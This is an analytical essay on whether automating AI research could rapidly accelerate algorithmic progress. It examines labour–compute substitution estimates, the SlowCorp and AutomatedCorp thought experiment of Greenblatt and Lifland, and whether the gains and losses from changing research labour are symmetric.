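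The assumed ratio of one to three is a more serious problem. A constant error in it would not affect the estimate of σ, but a change in the true ratio over the years would. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. The definitions may differ, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about this ratio. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute then appears on both sides of the near-frontier regression, and the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that the assumption could make this estimate badly wrong.

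The estimate for total compute has a different weakness. Laboratories bought more compute partly because they learned that bigger models worked better, and would have done so even if chips had not become cheaper. The regression attributes much of that increase to cheaper chips, which would make σ too high. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair.

The disagreement matters because σ changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Whitfill and Wu imagine AI systems that can fully replace human researchers, working on a fixed stock of chips. In terms of the Jones law, the growth of A then keeps speeding up under these conditions:

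- If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1.
- If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. With a weight of one third, r has to exceed 3. This is the correction that lowered Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI from 0.96 to 0.32.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so that even a constant human staff would make ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

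These conditions are about acceleration without end. With a σ of 0.9, effort could still rise many times over before the ceiling mattered.

### Ten million times more compute

One argument against a low σ is historical. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports that the compute used to train language models rose about ten-million-fold in roughly the decade after 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the deep-learning boom. Nobody has a matching record of the compute used for experiments, but if experiments took a fairly steady share of the total, research compute grew by a similar factor. The number of researchers grew far less.

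Suppose the research workforce grew 1,000-fold, so that compute per researcher rose 10,000-fold. With a σ of 0.7, labour's elasticity would have risen about 50-fold relative to that of compute. If labour and compute had mattered equally in 2012, a well-run laboratory would now spend only about 2 per cent of its research budget on compute. OpenAI spends around two thirds. That share would imply that labour's elasticity in 2012 was below 0.01, and that hiring more researchers then would have been nearly pointless.

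A low σ could still be right if better software tools also multiplied what each researcher could do, but they would have had to multiply it by thousands to keep the two inputs in balance. A σ of 0.7 is therefore hard to defend when the input is total compute, though the argument doesn't exclude a σ slightly below 1. At 0.9, the same 10,000-fold change would have shifted the ratio of the elasticities by a factor of less than three, and there would still be a ceiling.

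### Experiments near the frontier

The usual reply is that researchers need experiments at close to the scale of the models they are trying to improve. If the largest training runs also grew ten-million-fold, laboratories can run only about as many of these experiments as before, so compute never became abundant for this purpose. This would also explain why laboratories keep spending so much on compute, since they have to buy more each year to run the same number of experiments.

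The near-frontier view also weakens another argument against a ceiling. Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Better software would then increase both labour and the number of experiments, and if it increased them equally, acceleration would require only r > 1, whatever the value of σ. But if laboratories use the better algorithms to train more capable models on the same chips, an experiment at 1 per cent of the largest run still takes 1 per cent of that run's compute, so the number of such experiments doesn't rise. A laboratory could still run more experiments if it stopped making its largest models more capable and worked instead on reducing the compute needed to train models of the same capability.

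Forethought gives two arguments against the near-frontier view. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the laboratory's compute. Second, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. Algorithmic progress did not slow, as it should have if these experiments were the bottleneck.

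The argument from the record is fairly weak, for two reasons. The supply of chips inside the leading laboratories matters more than the world's supply, and it may have grown as fast as their training runs. Research labour also grew strongly over the decade, and unless σ is close to zero, that growth could have offset a modest fall in the number of experiments. The record is still evidence against the near-perfect complementarity that Whitfill and Wu found.

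It is harder to tell whether small experiments are good enough. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats the transfer of improvements from small models to large ones as a crux in the debate over rapid software progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. On its reading of the limited data, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do.

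### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, which limits progress even when labour and compute are both plentiful. Suppose improving a training method involves ten yes-or-no choices, and each choice depends on the result of the one before. If each experiment takes a week, the project takes ten weeks. Fifty times as many researchers and chips could run 50 such projects at once, but each would still take ten weeks.

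The laboratory could instead test every combination of choices at once. That would take one week but 1,024 experiments instead of ten, and each additional choice would double the number. More compute can therefore save time, but the amount needed rises steeply with the time saved. In the Jones law, this appears as a low λ, and a low σ could easily be mistaken for it. The seven orders of magnitude of extra compute are not evidence against a low λ, because they increased the amount of work that laboratories could do in parallel.

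Laboratories can also shorten the sequence by training smaller models, stopping failing runs early, and having AI systems read each result and set up the next run within minutes. If each week consists of four days of running and three days of human preparation, eliminating the preparation makes the project 1.75 times as fast. Better judgment could help more by removing steps. A researcher who correctly guesses five of the ten choices halves the number of weeks, which is one reason smarter researchers might be worth much more than extra ones.

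### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

The estimates so far assume that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption for language models. Ho and colleagues had estimated that training algorithms for these models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible.

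They first removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error rate. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use, the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and for other techniques they didn't test brings the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

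They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training scale of 2023 gives a factor of 352, even for a transformer without its later refinements. The switch from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data also gave a gain that depends on scale, which they estimate at a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. All the improvements together give a factor of about 3,360, and these two account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

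The 2023 figures are extrapolated a long way from small models, and the LSTM result is sensitive to tuning. The study also leaves out everything since 2023, including reasoning models. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. It found that improvements that work without much compute reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5, while the most important improvements depended on having more compute.

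This affects r because part of the measured progress came from growing compute instead of new ideas. Once the transformer existed, its advantage over the LSTM widened each time laboratories trained a larger model, even if nobody invented anything. Dividing the growth of A by the growth of research effort counts that widening as a return to research. Whether there is any measured progress can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same technique for activating only part of the network. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which the technique saves a constant factor of two.

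The findings also bear on whether small experiments are enough. The Kaplan rule misled people partly because it came from models that were too small, which supports the near-frontier view. The transformer is evidence against that view, because its advantage was already visible in tiny models, and Gundlach and colleagues could detect from them that it grew with scale. But they knew in advance which design had won, and an idea that looks worse than its rivals in small models would be much easier to miss.

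If training compute stopped growing, existing algorithms would stop gaining from scale, and further progress would have to come from new ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which better algorithms can be useless without more compute. In their example, capability equals T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. When A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000, and making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing until the laboratory has more compute. Automating research would then improve the algorithms without raising capability. The standard assumption is instead that capability equals A × T, so a tenfold improvement in algorithms always gives a tenfold gain.

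They also give a reason to doubt this would happen. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because compute was growing, which made such algorithms more useful. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that use those chips better, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. It is plausible, but compute grew throughout the period on record, so past data can't show how well researchers would adapt if that growth stopped.

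## Reason from a slower laboratory to a faster one

A laboratory with 50 times today's research labour and the same chips is hard to imagine. It is easier to picture one with today's chips and far fewer or slower people. In May 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used such a laboratory to estimate what automating AI research would do, with help from the forecaster Eli Lifland. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, in effect follow three steps:

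1. Describe a laboratory with the computing power of a leading AI company but much less research labour.
2. Judge how much more slowly its algorithms would improve.
3. Assume that a similarly large increase in labour would speed progress up by about the same factor.

The last step is the symmetry assumption. Someone who accepts it should expect a lot from automation if they think the weaker laboratory would do far worse than the real one, and little if they think it would do almost as well.

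### The three companies

Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has much less labour, and AutomatedCorp has much more. Greenblatt and Lifland measure the companies' computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
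| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | Leading company after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years | about 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

All three columns describe the same calendar year in a company with 10 million chips. The chip numbers differ because each column measures time by how much work its researchers get done. People who work 50 times more slowly get about a week's work done in the year, so to them the chips seem to run 50 times as fast. The table shows this as 50 times as many chips for one week. AI researchers who work 50 times faster than people get 50 years' work done in the year, and to them the same chips seem 50 times scarcer. Multiplying chips by time gives about 10 million chip-years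 in every column, so only the labour differs.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves, which would make SlowCorp at least about 10 times slower. They then infer that AutomatedCorp would improve its algorithms at least about 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20. All of these figures are judgments rather than measurements, and the post offers no data on laboratories that lost most of their staff.

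Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the same reversal without the numbers. They argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, and they take this as a reason to expect substantial gains from a much larger AI workforce.

### What the comparison leaves out on purpose

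Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore some features of the table that come from how it represents speed. With 50 years available, AutomatedCorp could spend five of them on a single training run using 50,000 chips. The real company would have to fit the same run into a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, which works only if the run splits well across that many chips. They also ask readers to ignore any trouble SlowCorp would have spreading its work over 500 million chips.

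Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the automated company uses a fifth of its computing power to run its AI researchers, or about 10 chips for each of the 200,000 researchers. This leaves 8 million chip-years for experiments instead of 10 million, a small loss compared with the change in labour. By then, better algorithms would also have reduced the computing power that many experiments need. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that 100 chips might take a week to train a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

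The 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock, plus gains from better coordination and from handing easy tasks to weaker, faster models, so it doesn't mean that each AI system thinks 50 times faster than a person. The speed and the number of copies come essentially from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland co-wrote, though Greenblatt's own estimate was similar. The first systems able to do all AI research might be slower and fewer, so AutomatedCorp may represent a company some time after full automation.

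This workforce of 200,000 researchers at 50 times human speed does the work of 10 million at normal speed, which is not unusual among such estimates. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs.

A further assumption is that the AI researchers think differently enough from one another. Even 200,000 copies of one excellent researcher might all miss an idea that a more varied group of people could find. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that someone has solved this problem.

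### The arithmetic of a tenfold speed-up

The two steps between the companies are not the same size. NormalCorp has 5 times as many people as SlowCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these numbers because a large workforce probably suffers more from duplicated work than a small one. Their choice is roughly equivalent to a crowding exponent of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, applied to the number of people but not to their speed. Leaving quality aside, effective labour then changes by

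SlowCorp to NormalCorp: 50 × 5^0.7 ≈ 154

NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp: 50 × 50^0.3 ≈ 162

Suppose that the pace of progress is proportional to effective labour raised to a constant power e, with computing power fixed. If 154 times less labour makes progress 10 times slower, then

e = ln 10 / ln 154 ≈ 0.46

and 162 times more labour makes progress 162^0.46, or about 10 times, faster. Greenblatt and Lifland don't carry out this second calculation, but it makes the third step of their procedure explicit. The symmetry assumption amounts to using the same e in both directions.

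The next table repeats the calculation for different judgments of SlowCorp. Its last two columns separate the effect of speed from the effect of numbers.

| Judged slowdown of SlowCorp | e | Speed-up of AutomatedCorp | With 50 times the speed only | With 50 times the people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.22 | 3 times | 2.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 0.46 | 10 times | 6 times | 1.7 times |
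| 20 times | 0.59 | 21 times | 10 times | 2 times |
| 30 times | 0.67 | 31 times | 14 times | 2.2 times |

The speed-up is almost identical to the slowdown in every row because the two changes in effective labour are nearly equal. The procedure therefore adds no information about AI research beyond the initial judgment and the symmetry assumption. A reader who can't say whether SlowCorp would be 3 or 30 times slower is left with the same uncertainty about how much faster AutomatedCorp would be.

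The last two columns show what 50 times the research labour would do. If SlowCorp's slowdown is tenfold, the gain is 1.7 times when the extra labour is more people working at the usual speed, and 6 times when it is the same number of people working 50 times faster. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage therefore comes from speed, assuming that a researcher who is twice as fast is worth twice as much labour, with no loss to crowding.

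The same exponents imply that a laboratory would be about 2.1 times slower with a tenth of the people, and about 2.9 times slower if its people worked at a tenth of the speed. Either slowdown is a real loss, but "dramatically" may be too strong. Anyone who agrees with Chan and colleagues that a tenfold cut would be dramatic should probably judge SlowCorp to be more than 10 times slower.

Budget data offer a partial check on the initial judgment. If labour has an elasticity of one third, as Ho and Whitfill's central figure for OpenAI suggests, SlowCorp would be about 5.4 times slower and AutomatedCorp about 5.4 times faster. Both figures are below Greenblatt and Lifland's minimum of 10. Labour therefore seems to matter more in the thought experiment than in laboratories' own spending, but the gap isn't decisive because a budget share is reliable only for small changes in labour.

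The answer depends less on crowding. Suppose SlowCorp is 10 times slower and the exponent for the first step stays at 0.7. Using 0.4 instead of 0.3 for the second step raises AutomatedCorp's speed-up from about 10 to 12 times. Using 0.7 for both steps raises it to 21 times, close to Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess, although they don't say they reached it this way.

One reader of the post thought a factor of 10 was more likely than 20, because large projects are hard to manage and 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt replied that an exponent of 0.4 was about the harshest penalty he had heard of. Even at that value, 50 times the workers give about 5 times the speed, and AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times faster. His post is more cautious and uses 0.3.

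### How much better researchers are worth

The arithmetic so far leaves out researcher quality, which also differs between the companies. NormalCorp has a core of about 300 experienced researchers and engineers and perhaps a fifth of the best 1,000 people in the world. Most of the rest are more like typical technology workers, recruited over a few years with high salaries. SlowCorp's researchers are all at or below the median, while everyone at AutomatedCorp is as good as the best.

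Leaving out researcher quality makes no difference if it matters equally in both steps. Suppose losing its best people halves SlowCorp's effective labour again. The tenfold slowdown now results from a 309-fold cut in labour, so e drops to 0.40. If better researchers also double AutomatedCorp's effective labour, its speed-up is still about 10 times. If they instead increase it tenfold, the speed-up is about 19 times, which could also explain the best guess of 20.

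The error can also go the other way. If SlowCorp loses a factor of five by not having the best people, and AutomatedCorp gains a factor of two by having only the best, the speed-up falls to about 7 times. This would happen if a few excellent researchers made most of the important decisions and employing more of them added little. All these quality factors are invented, and they cannot be estimated from the thought experiment.

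Greenblatt and Lifland considered a more symmetrical version, in which every researcher at SlowCorp is worse by the gap between the median and the best few researchers at a leading company, and every researcher at AutomatedCorp is better by the same gap. AutomatedCorp's best researchers would then be far better than any human. Greenblatt and Lifland preferred the original version because people find it easier to judge researchers within the human range, and because automated research will more likely begin with many systems that match the best humans.

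### Other ways to set up the comparison

People can't start and finish some kinds of work in a week. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks, with the same 10 million chip-years, to compensate for the time its staff would lose getting started. Another option is to ask how long SlowCorp would need to match a year's progress at NormalCorp.

Readers proposed larger changes. One suggested giving all three companies 50 years and 200,000 chips, and varying only the hours that people work. SlowCorp's staff would work for about four hours once a year, NormalCorp's for about a month each year, and AutomatedCorp's continuously. Total working hours and chip-years would be about the same as before, but the reader expected this SlowCorp to achieve much more than the original, though still far less than AutomatedCorp.

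The difference came from the hardware. Ten times as many chips usually can't finish a training run ten times as fast, because moving data between them takes time. The reader knew that the original comparison excluded this problem but couldn't stop it from influencing the answer. If other people's estimates of SlowCorp's slowdown also include this problem, they are too high, and so are the speed-ups inferred from them.

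Greenblatt answered by keeping 10 million chips in every company and changing how fast they run. SlowCorp's chips would be 50 times faster than an H100 and AutomatedCorp's 50 times slower. The reader added that everything else would have to change to match, including networks, parts deliveries and the rate at which websites let a company download data. Greenblatt doubted that these mattered much over one year.

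Another reader preferred to imagine a SlowCorp that had always been short of labour, instead of one that suddenly lost most of its staff. Such a company would have automated much more of its experimental work, and its largest training runs might use far more chips at once and finish within a day. The reader expected it to progress more slowly than today's companies but much faster than the original SlowCorp, though they couldn't guess how fast. This version seems to suit the procedure better, because it keeps the shortage of labour without the shock of a sudden change, but it makes the second step, judging the slowdown, much harder.

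A third version describes extra AI labour as more people who can think for longer between experiments. SlowCorp would then have fewer, more distracted staff. The reader who proposed this version wanted separate estimates of how much extra thinking improves an experiment's design and how much researchers gain by designing experiments together. The reader tentatively expected the returns to extra thinking to fall off quickly. An advantage of this version is that it could be tested in a working laboratory, for example by giving teams the same number of chips but different amounts of time to plan.

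Someone else proposed replacing intuition with simple models of how discoveries depend on one another. Extra labour would help more in a model where many routes lead to the same result, because a company could try another route when one was blocked. Greenblatt doubted that such models would add much to existing estimates of crowding and evidence on how laboratories already divide their work.

### From a faster laboratory to years of progress

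If automation speeds up algorithmic research more than 20-fold, Greenblatt and Lifland find it hard to see how the following year could bring less than three years' worth of overall AI progress. This is a much smaller claim than saying the year would bring 20 years' worth. They assume that AI systems reach AutomatedCorp's level before 2032 and that the company pushes ahead without outside obstacles.

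The Jones law gives a rough check on this claim. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, and that research effort jumps enough to make progress 20 times faster at first, then stays level. Progress then slows as A rises. The first year brings 2.9 years' worth of progress at the old pace if β is 1, and 4.5 years' worth if β is 0.5.

But overall progress also depends on training compute. If algorithms account for half of it (an invented share) and the other half continues at its usual pace, the totals drop to 1.9 and 2.8 years. Reaching three years would take a β of about 0.4, or help from the improved AI systems, which would add to research effort during the year. Greenblatt and Lifland expect such help, so their figure is reasonable if the 20-fold speed-up is right. With a β of 0.5, halving the speed-up to 10-fold would lower the total only from 2.8 to 2.2 years.

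Greenblatt and Lifland think the initial speed-up is probably the biggest point of disagreement about whether automation would make AI progress much faster. Greenblatt told a reader that anyone who expects a speed-up of more than 15-fold should think a software intelligence explosion likely. According to the post, if it took four years to get from o3, an OpenAI model of 2025, to fully automated research, another four years' worth of progress would probably be a very large step. In an August 2026 interview with Greenblatt on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host described the expected result of four or five more years' progress as an AI system that could do practically any job.

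Other forecasters have been more doubtful. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked 8 experts and 10 experienced forecasters how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the question as whether progress equal to that of the six years from 2018 to 2024 could happen in two. The forecasters put the chance at 18 per cent if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

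That condition is much weaker than the one behind AutomatedCorp, which has 200,000 researchers at the level of the world's best, all working 50 times faster than people. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give 18 per cent in the survey and still expect AutomatedCorp to be 10 times faster than NormalCorp. But the survey is a reason not to apply the 10-fold or 20-fold figure to the first AI systems that beat researchers at long projects, since a company might need considerably more time and computing power to get from those systems to AutomatedCorp.

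## Check whether gains and losses are symmetric

Imagine a graph with a laboratory's research labour along the bottom and the pace of its algorithmic progress up the side, while its computing power stays fixed. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. On such a graph the slope at any point is the elasticity, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Write P(k) for the pace of progress with k times today's labour. The symmetry assumption is then

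P(k) / P(1) = P(1) / P(1/k)

With k = 50, the left side is the speed-up from 50 times more labour and the right side is the slowdown from 50 times less. The two are equal for every k if the curve is a straight line through the present point. If the curve flattens as labour grows, the slowdown is larger than the speed-up, and if it steepens, the speed-up is larger. An S-shaped curve also makes the two equal if its midpoint is at the present, but only a straight line does so from every starting point.

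Gains and losses can be symmetric even with diminishing returns. With a constant slope of 0.5, a 50-fold increase in labour raises the pace about sevenfold, and a 50-fold cut lowers it by the same factor. The symmetry fails only if the slope changes.

Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a small increase gains about as much as an equally small decrease loses. Hulten's theorem applies this idea to economies, using an industry's sales as a share of GDP to measure how much a small shock to it matters. Baqaee and Farhi, in *Research Agenda*, point out that US electricity production and the retailer Walmart have about the same share, roughly 3 per cent. They expect a large loss of electricity to reduce output far more than an equally large gain would raise it. A 50-fold change in research labour is also large enough for the curvature to matter.

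### The slow aliens

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland defend the symmetry assumption by asking why today's laboratories should have exactly the amount of labour beyond which more stops helping. They imagine aliens with about as much computing power as we have, whose researchers work 50 times more slowly than ours and are only as good as our median researcher. If these aliens considered automating their own research, the step up to an automated laboratory would look to them much like the step from SlowCorp, the imagined laboratory with too little labour, to a normal one.

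We know that the aliens' step up would help them a lot, because it leads to roughly where we are. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that if we can't tell whether our position resembles theirs, we should expect about as much from our own step up. Evidence from other research fields can't distinguish our position from the aliens', since they could cite the same fields. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that returns to labour must eventually fall, for instance once researchers have done all the useful theory and can choose the best experiments in advance. But they see no particular reason to think we are close to that limit.

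The argument depends on treating positions as equally likely when we can't tell them apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that returns are steady up to some level of labour and then collapse, and that this level lies somewhere within a range of twelve factors of ten. A 50-fold increase in labour covers 1.7 of them. If the collapse is equally likely to come in any of the twelve, the chance that it comes within our next 50-fold increase is about 14 per cent, and the aliens face the same chance. This is a good reason not to assume that returns collapse just above today's level of labour.

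But the thought experiment gives no reason to assume that the collapse is equally likely at each factof of ten rather than at each additional researcher. If it were equally likely at each additional researcher, about 90 per cent of the probability would lie in the highest factor of ten, and we would almost certainly be safe. On the other hand, laboratories hire until another researcher is barely worth the cost, so their staffing levels may tend to be near any bend in the curve.

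It also fails to rule out a gradual bend. Suppose that successive 50-fold increases in labour speed up progress by factors of 20, 10, 5 and 2.5. Each factor is half the one before, so a laboratory that assumed symmetry would overestimate its next speed-up by a factor of two at any point in the sequence. The aliens would make the same mistake. Both of us could learn about this kind of bend from evidence in other fields, even though neither of us could use that evidence to tell whether we had reached a special point.

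### What we can observe and the aliens can't

We may also be able to distinguish our situation from the aliens'. If research needs labour and compute in fairly fixed proportions, much of the aliens' hardware would sit idle while slow researchers prepared the next experiment, and few of them would ask for more hardware. Our laboratories spend heavily on chips for experiments, which is evidence that we are not in the aliens' position, though we can't tell from it how much more progress additional labour could bring.

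Another test is to compare current performance with known limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on a chip. If kernels reach 50 per cent of the possible efficiency, further research can at most double it. Aliens with less research behind them might have kernels at 5 per cent, which would leave room for a 20-fold gain. An analyst who checked many parts of AI research this way could find that we are closer to the limits than the aliens are, or that both are still far away.

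Greenblatt and Lifland are sceptical of such arguments. They doubt that anyone who hasn't run experiments that vary the amount of labour could become confident that laboratories already use their chips almost as well as possible. They add that someone who holds this view must also believe that an observer in SlowCorp's world would have seen different evidence and reached a different conclusion. That seems easy to accept, because such an observer might see idle chips and poor kernels. Their first doubt is stronger, because a list of known limits covers only the kinds of improvement that researchers have already thought of.

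### Crowding, starting up and the best people

Crowding makes gains and losses unequal only if it gets worse as the laboratory grows. With a constant exponent of 0.7, 50 times as many people always do about 15 times as much work, so the line is flatter but still straight. If the exponent is 0.7 below today's size and 0.3 above it, the line bends, and a 50-fold cut in staff divides effective labour by about 15 while a 50-fold increase multiplies it by only 3.2.

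Greenblatt and Lifland allowed for this by comparing a 5-fold cut in staff with a 50-fold increase, which seems generous enough. A commenter on the post objected that the difficulty of choosing priorities and combining results might grow faster than the number of research groups. Greenblatt answered that AI systems might coordinate much better than people. Crowding also doesn't reduce the gain from speed.

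A separate problem is that researchers need time to get started, and SlowCorp has only one week instead of a year. Suppose getting started takes two days. A five-day week then has three useful days and a 250-day working year has 248, so going from a year to a week cuts useful time by a factor of about 83 instead of 50. Going from one year to 50 years still multiplies it by about 50. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that 50 uninterrupted years might be worth more than 50 separate ones, for similar reasons, but they expect the one-week limit to have the larger effect.

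This asymmetry comes mostly from how they represent slow researchers. A laboratory whose staff worked 50 times more slowly would not have to restart its projects every week, so the lost days are not evidence about the real curve. They can still mislead someone judging how badly SlowCorp would do. Giving SlowCorp two weeks, as Greenblatt and Lifland suggest, would overcorrect in this example, because it leaves only a 31-fold cut in useful time.

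Researcher quality is harder to treat symmetrically, because SlowCorp loses its best people while the automated company improves its typical ones. In a laboratory of five, four people might have one good idea a year each while the fifth has six. If progress depends on the total number of ideas, reducing the fifth person to one idea halves the laboratory's speed, and raising the others to six triples it. If progress depends only on the best person's judgment, reducing the fifth person to the others' level makes the laboratory six times slower, and raising the others makes no difference.

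Making every researcher worse or better by the same amount doesn't fully solve this. We have never seen what researchers far beyond the human range would achieve, so equal changes in skill could still produce unequal changes in progress.

### Research practices built for today's mix

The reader who preferred a SlowCorp that had always been short of labour argued that the original would struggle both because it has less labour and because it inherited methods designed for laboratories with far more labour per chip. Automation would reverse the labour shortage but not the mismatch in methods, since an automated laboratory would also inherit unsuitable ones. Greenblatt had argued that AI research has already coped with an enormous change in compute, but the reader pointed out that laboratories had years to adapt.

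Suppose that a laboratory would eventually work seven times faster with 50 times more labour and seven times slower with 50 times less, but that it would work at half those speeds until it adapted its methods. A sudden loss of labour would then make it 14 times slower at first, while a sudden gain would make it only 3.5 times faster. Anyone who estimated the initial slowdown correctly and assumed symmetry would predict a 14-fold speedup, which is twice even the eventual gain.

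Supply chains show a similar difference between the short run and the long run. When a supplier fails, other suppliers of the same input can't immediately produce more or redirect their goods, according to *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025). Inputs therefore look like complements at first. The paper cites evidence that they are complements over a quarter and weak substitutes over a year. It also finds that small positive and negative shocks have symmetric effects in the long run. This supports comparing laboratories that have had time to adapt, but a finding about small shocks doesn't establish symmetry for a 50-fold change.

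The automated company might adapt quickly. If rewriting its tools would take people six months, researchers working 50 times faster could do it in less than four days. New data centres and long training runs would still take time. The reader thought the mismatch would probably not hold the automated company back for long. If so, it mainly makes SlowCorp look worse than it should.

### Wheat, land and water

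The balance of spending between labour and compute poses a more serious problem. If a normal laboratory already spends the right amount on each, SlowCorp and the automated company depart from that balance in opposite directions. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this with growing wheat on a fixed area of land. A farm with a hundredth of the water would grow far less wheat, but one with 100 times as much would grow hardly any more.

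The substitution formula shows how large this asymmetry could be. In the table, labour and compute have equal shares of spending today, compute stays fixed, and the pace of progress is proportional to research effort (λ = 1).

| σ | Speed-up from 50 times more labour | Slowdown from 50 times less labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 1 | 7.1 times | 7.1 times |
| 0.83 | 4.8 times | 10.4 times |
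| 0.7 | 3.4 times | 14.8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.96 times | 25.5 times |
| 0 | none | 50 times |

The row for 0.5 describes a project with six months of experiments and six months of human work, one after the other. If people work 50 times faster, the experiments still take six months, so the project takes just over six months instead of twelve. If people work 50 times more slowly, it takes 25.5 years. Losing labour could therefore slow a laboratory far more than adding labour would speed it up. At 0.83, the lowest value Davidson thought likely in his Forethought note, the slowdown is about twice as large as the speed-up.

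In every row, the two factors multiply to 50. This follows from considering a laboratory with 50 times as much of both inputs, and so 50 times the research effort. Removing its extra chips leaves the laboratory we were asking about, with 50 times the labour and today's compute. Because the two inputs have equal weight, losing the chips slows research as much as losing the same proportion of labour would. The speed-up from extra labour is therefore 50 divided by the slowdown from missing labour.

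With equal shares, the substitution formula reverses the inference from SlowCorp, so a larger slowdown from cutting labour implies a smaller speed-up from adding it. Someone who thinks 50 times less labour would make progress 20 times slower would, assuming symmetry, expect 50 times more labour to make it 20 times faster. The formula implies a speed-up of only 2.5 times. If they instead think progress would be only five times slower, it implies a speed-up of ten times.

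A severe slowdown could mean that labour matters more than laboratories' budgets imply, so the line is steep on both sides of the present. It could also mean that the budgets are an accurate guide and the line bends. If we assume symmetry, the whole slowdown comes from the slope. The calculation with equal shares instead fixes the slope at one half, so anything beyond a sevenfold slowdown comes from the bend. We can't tell which explanation is right from a judgment about SlowCorp.

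If λ is below 1, the speedup from adding labour and the slowdown from cutting it are both smaller. With λ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, 50 times more labour speeds up progress only 1.4 times, and 50 times less slows it about fivefold. So even when cutting labour slows progress only moderately, the gains from adding labour can level off sharply.

Comparing a laboratory with one that has the same people but a fiftieth of the chips, rather than one with less labour, avoids the symmetry assumption. The result depends on λ, which measures how research scales when both inputs grow together. If λ is 1, the speed-up from 50 times more labour equals 50 divided by the slowdown from having a fiftieth of the chips, even when the inputs have unequal weights. For example, if a laboratory would be 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the chips, ten times the labour would make it four times faster with a λ of 1, but only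 about 1.3 times faster with a λ of 0.5.

### What budgets reveal about our position

A formula with a ceiling can also mislead if its weights don't suit the starting point. A single researcher with all of a leading laboratory's chips, assuming equal weights and a σ of 0.5, would conclude that unlimited extra staff could at most double the pace. But a few thousand people plainly achieve more than twice as much as one. The equal weights are wrong because the researcher has far more chips than one person could use, which makes extra chips nearly worthless and extra people extremely valuable.

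We can avoid this mistake by looking at budgets. If labour and compute have equal weights today and σ is 0.5, a laboratory with a fiftieth of the labour would gain 0.98 per cent from one per cent more labour and 0.02 per cent from one per cent more compute. The slow aliens would therefore want to spend almost everything on people, while a laboratory with 50 times more labour would want to spend almost everything on chips. Real laboratories buy a lot of both, which suggests that neither input is yet close to worthless.

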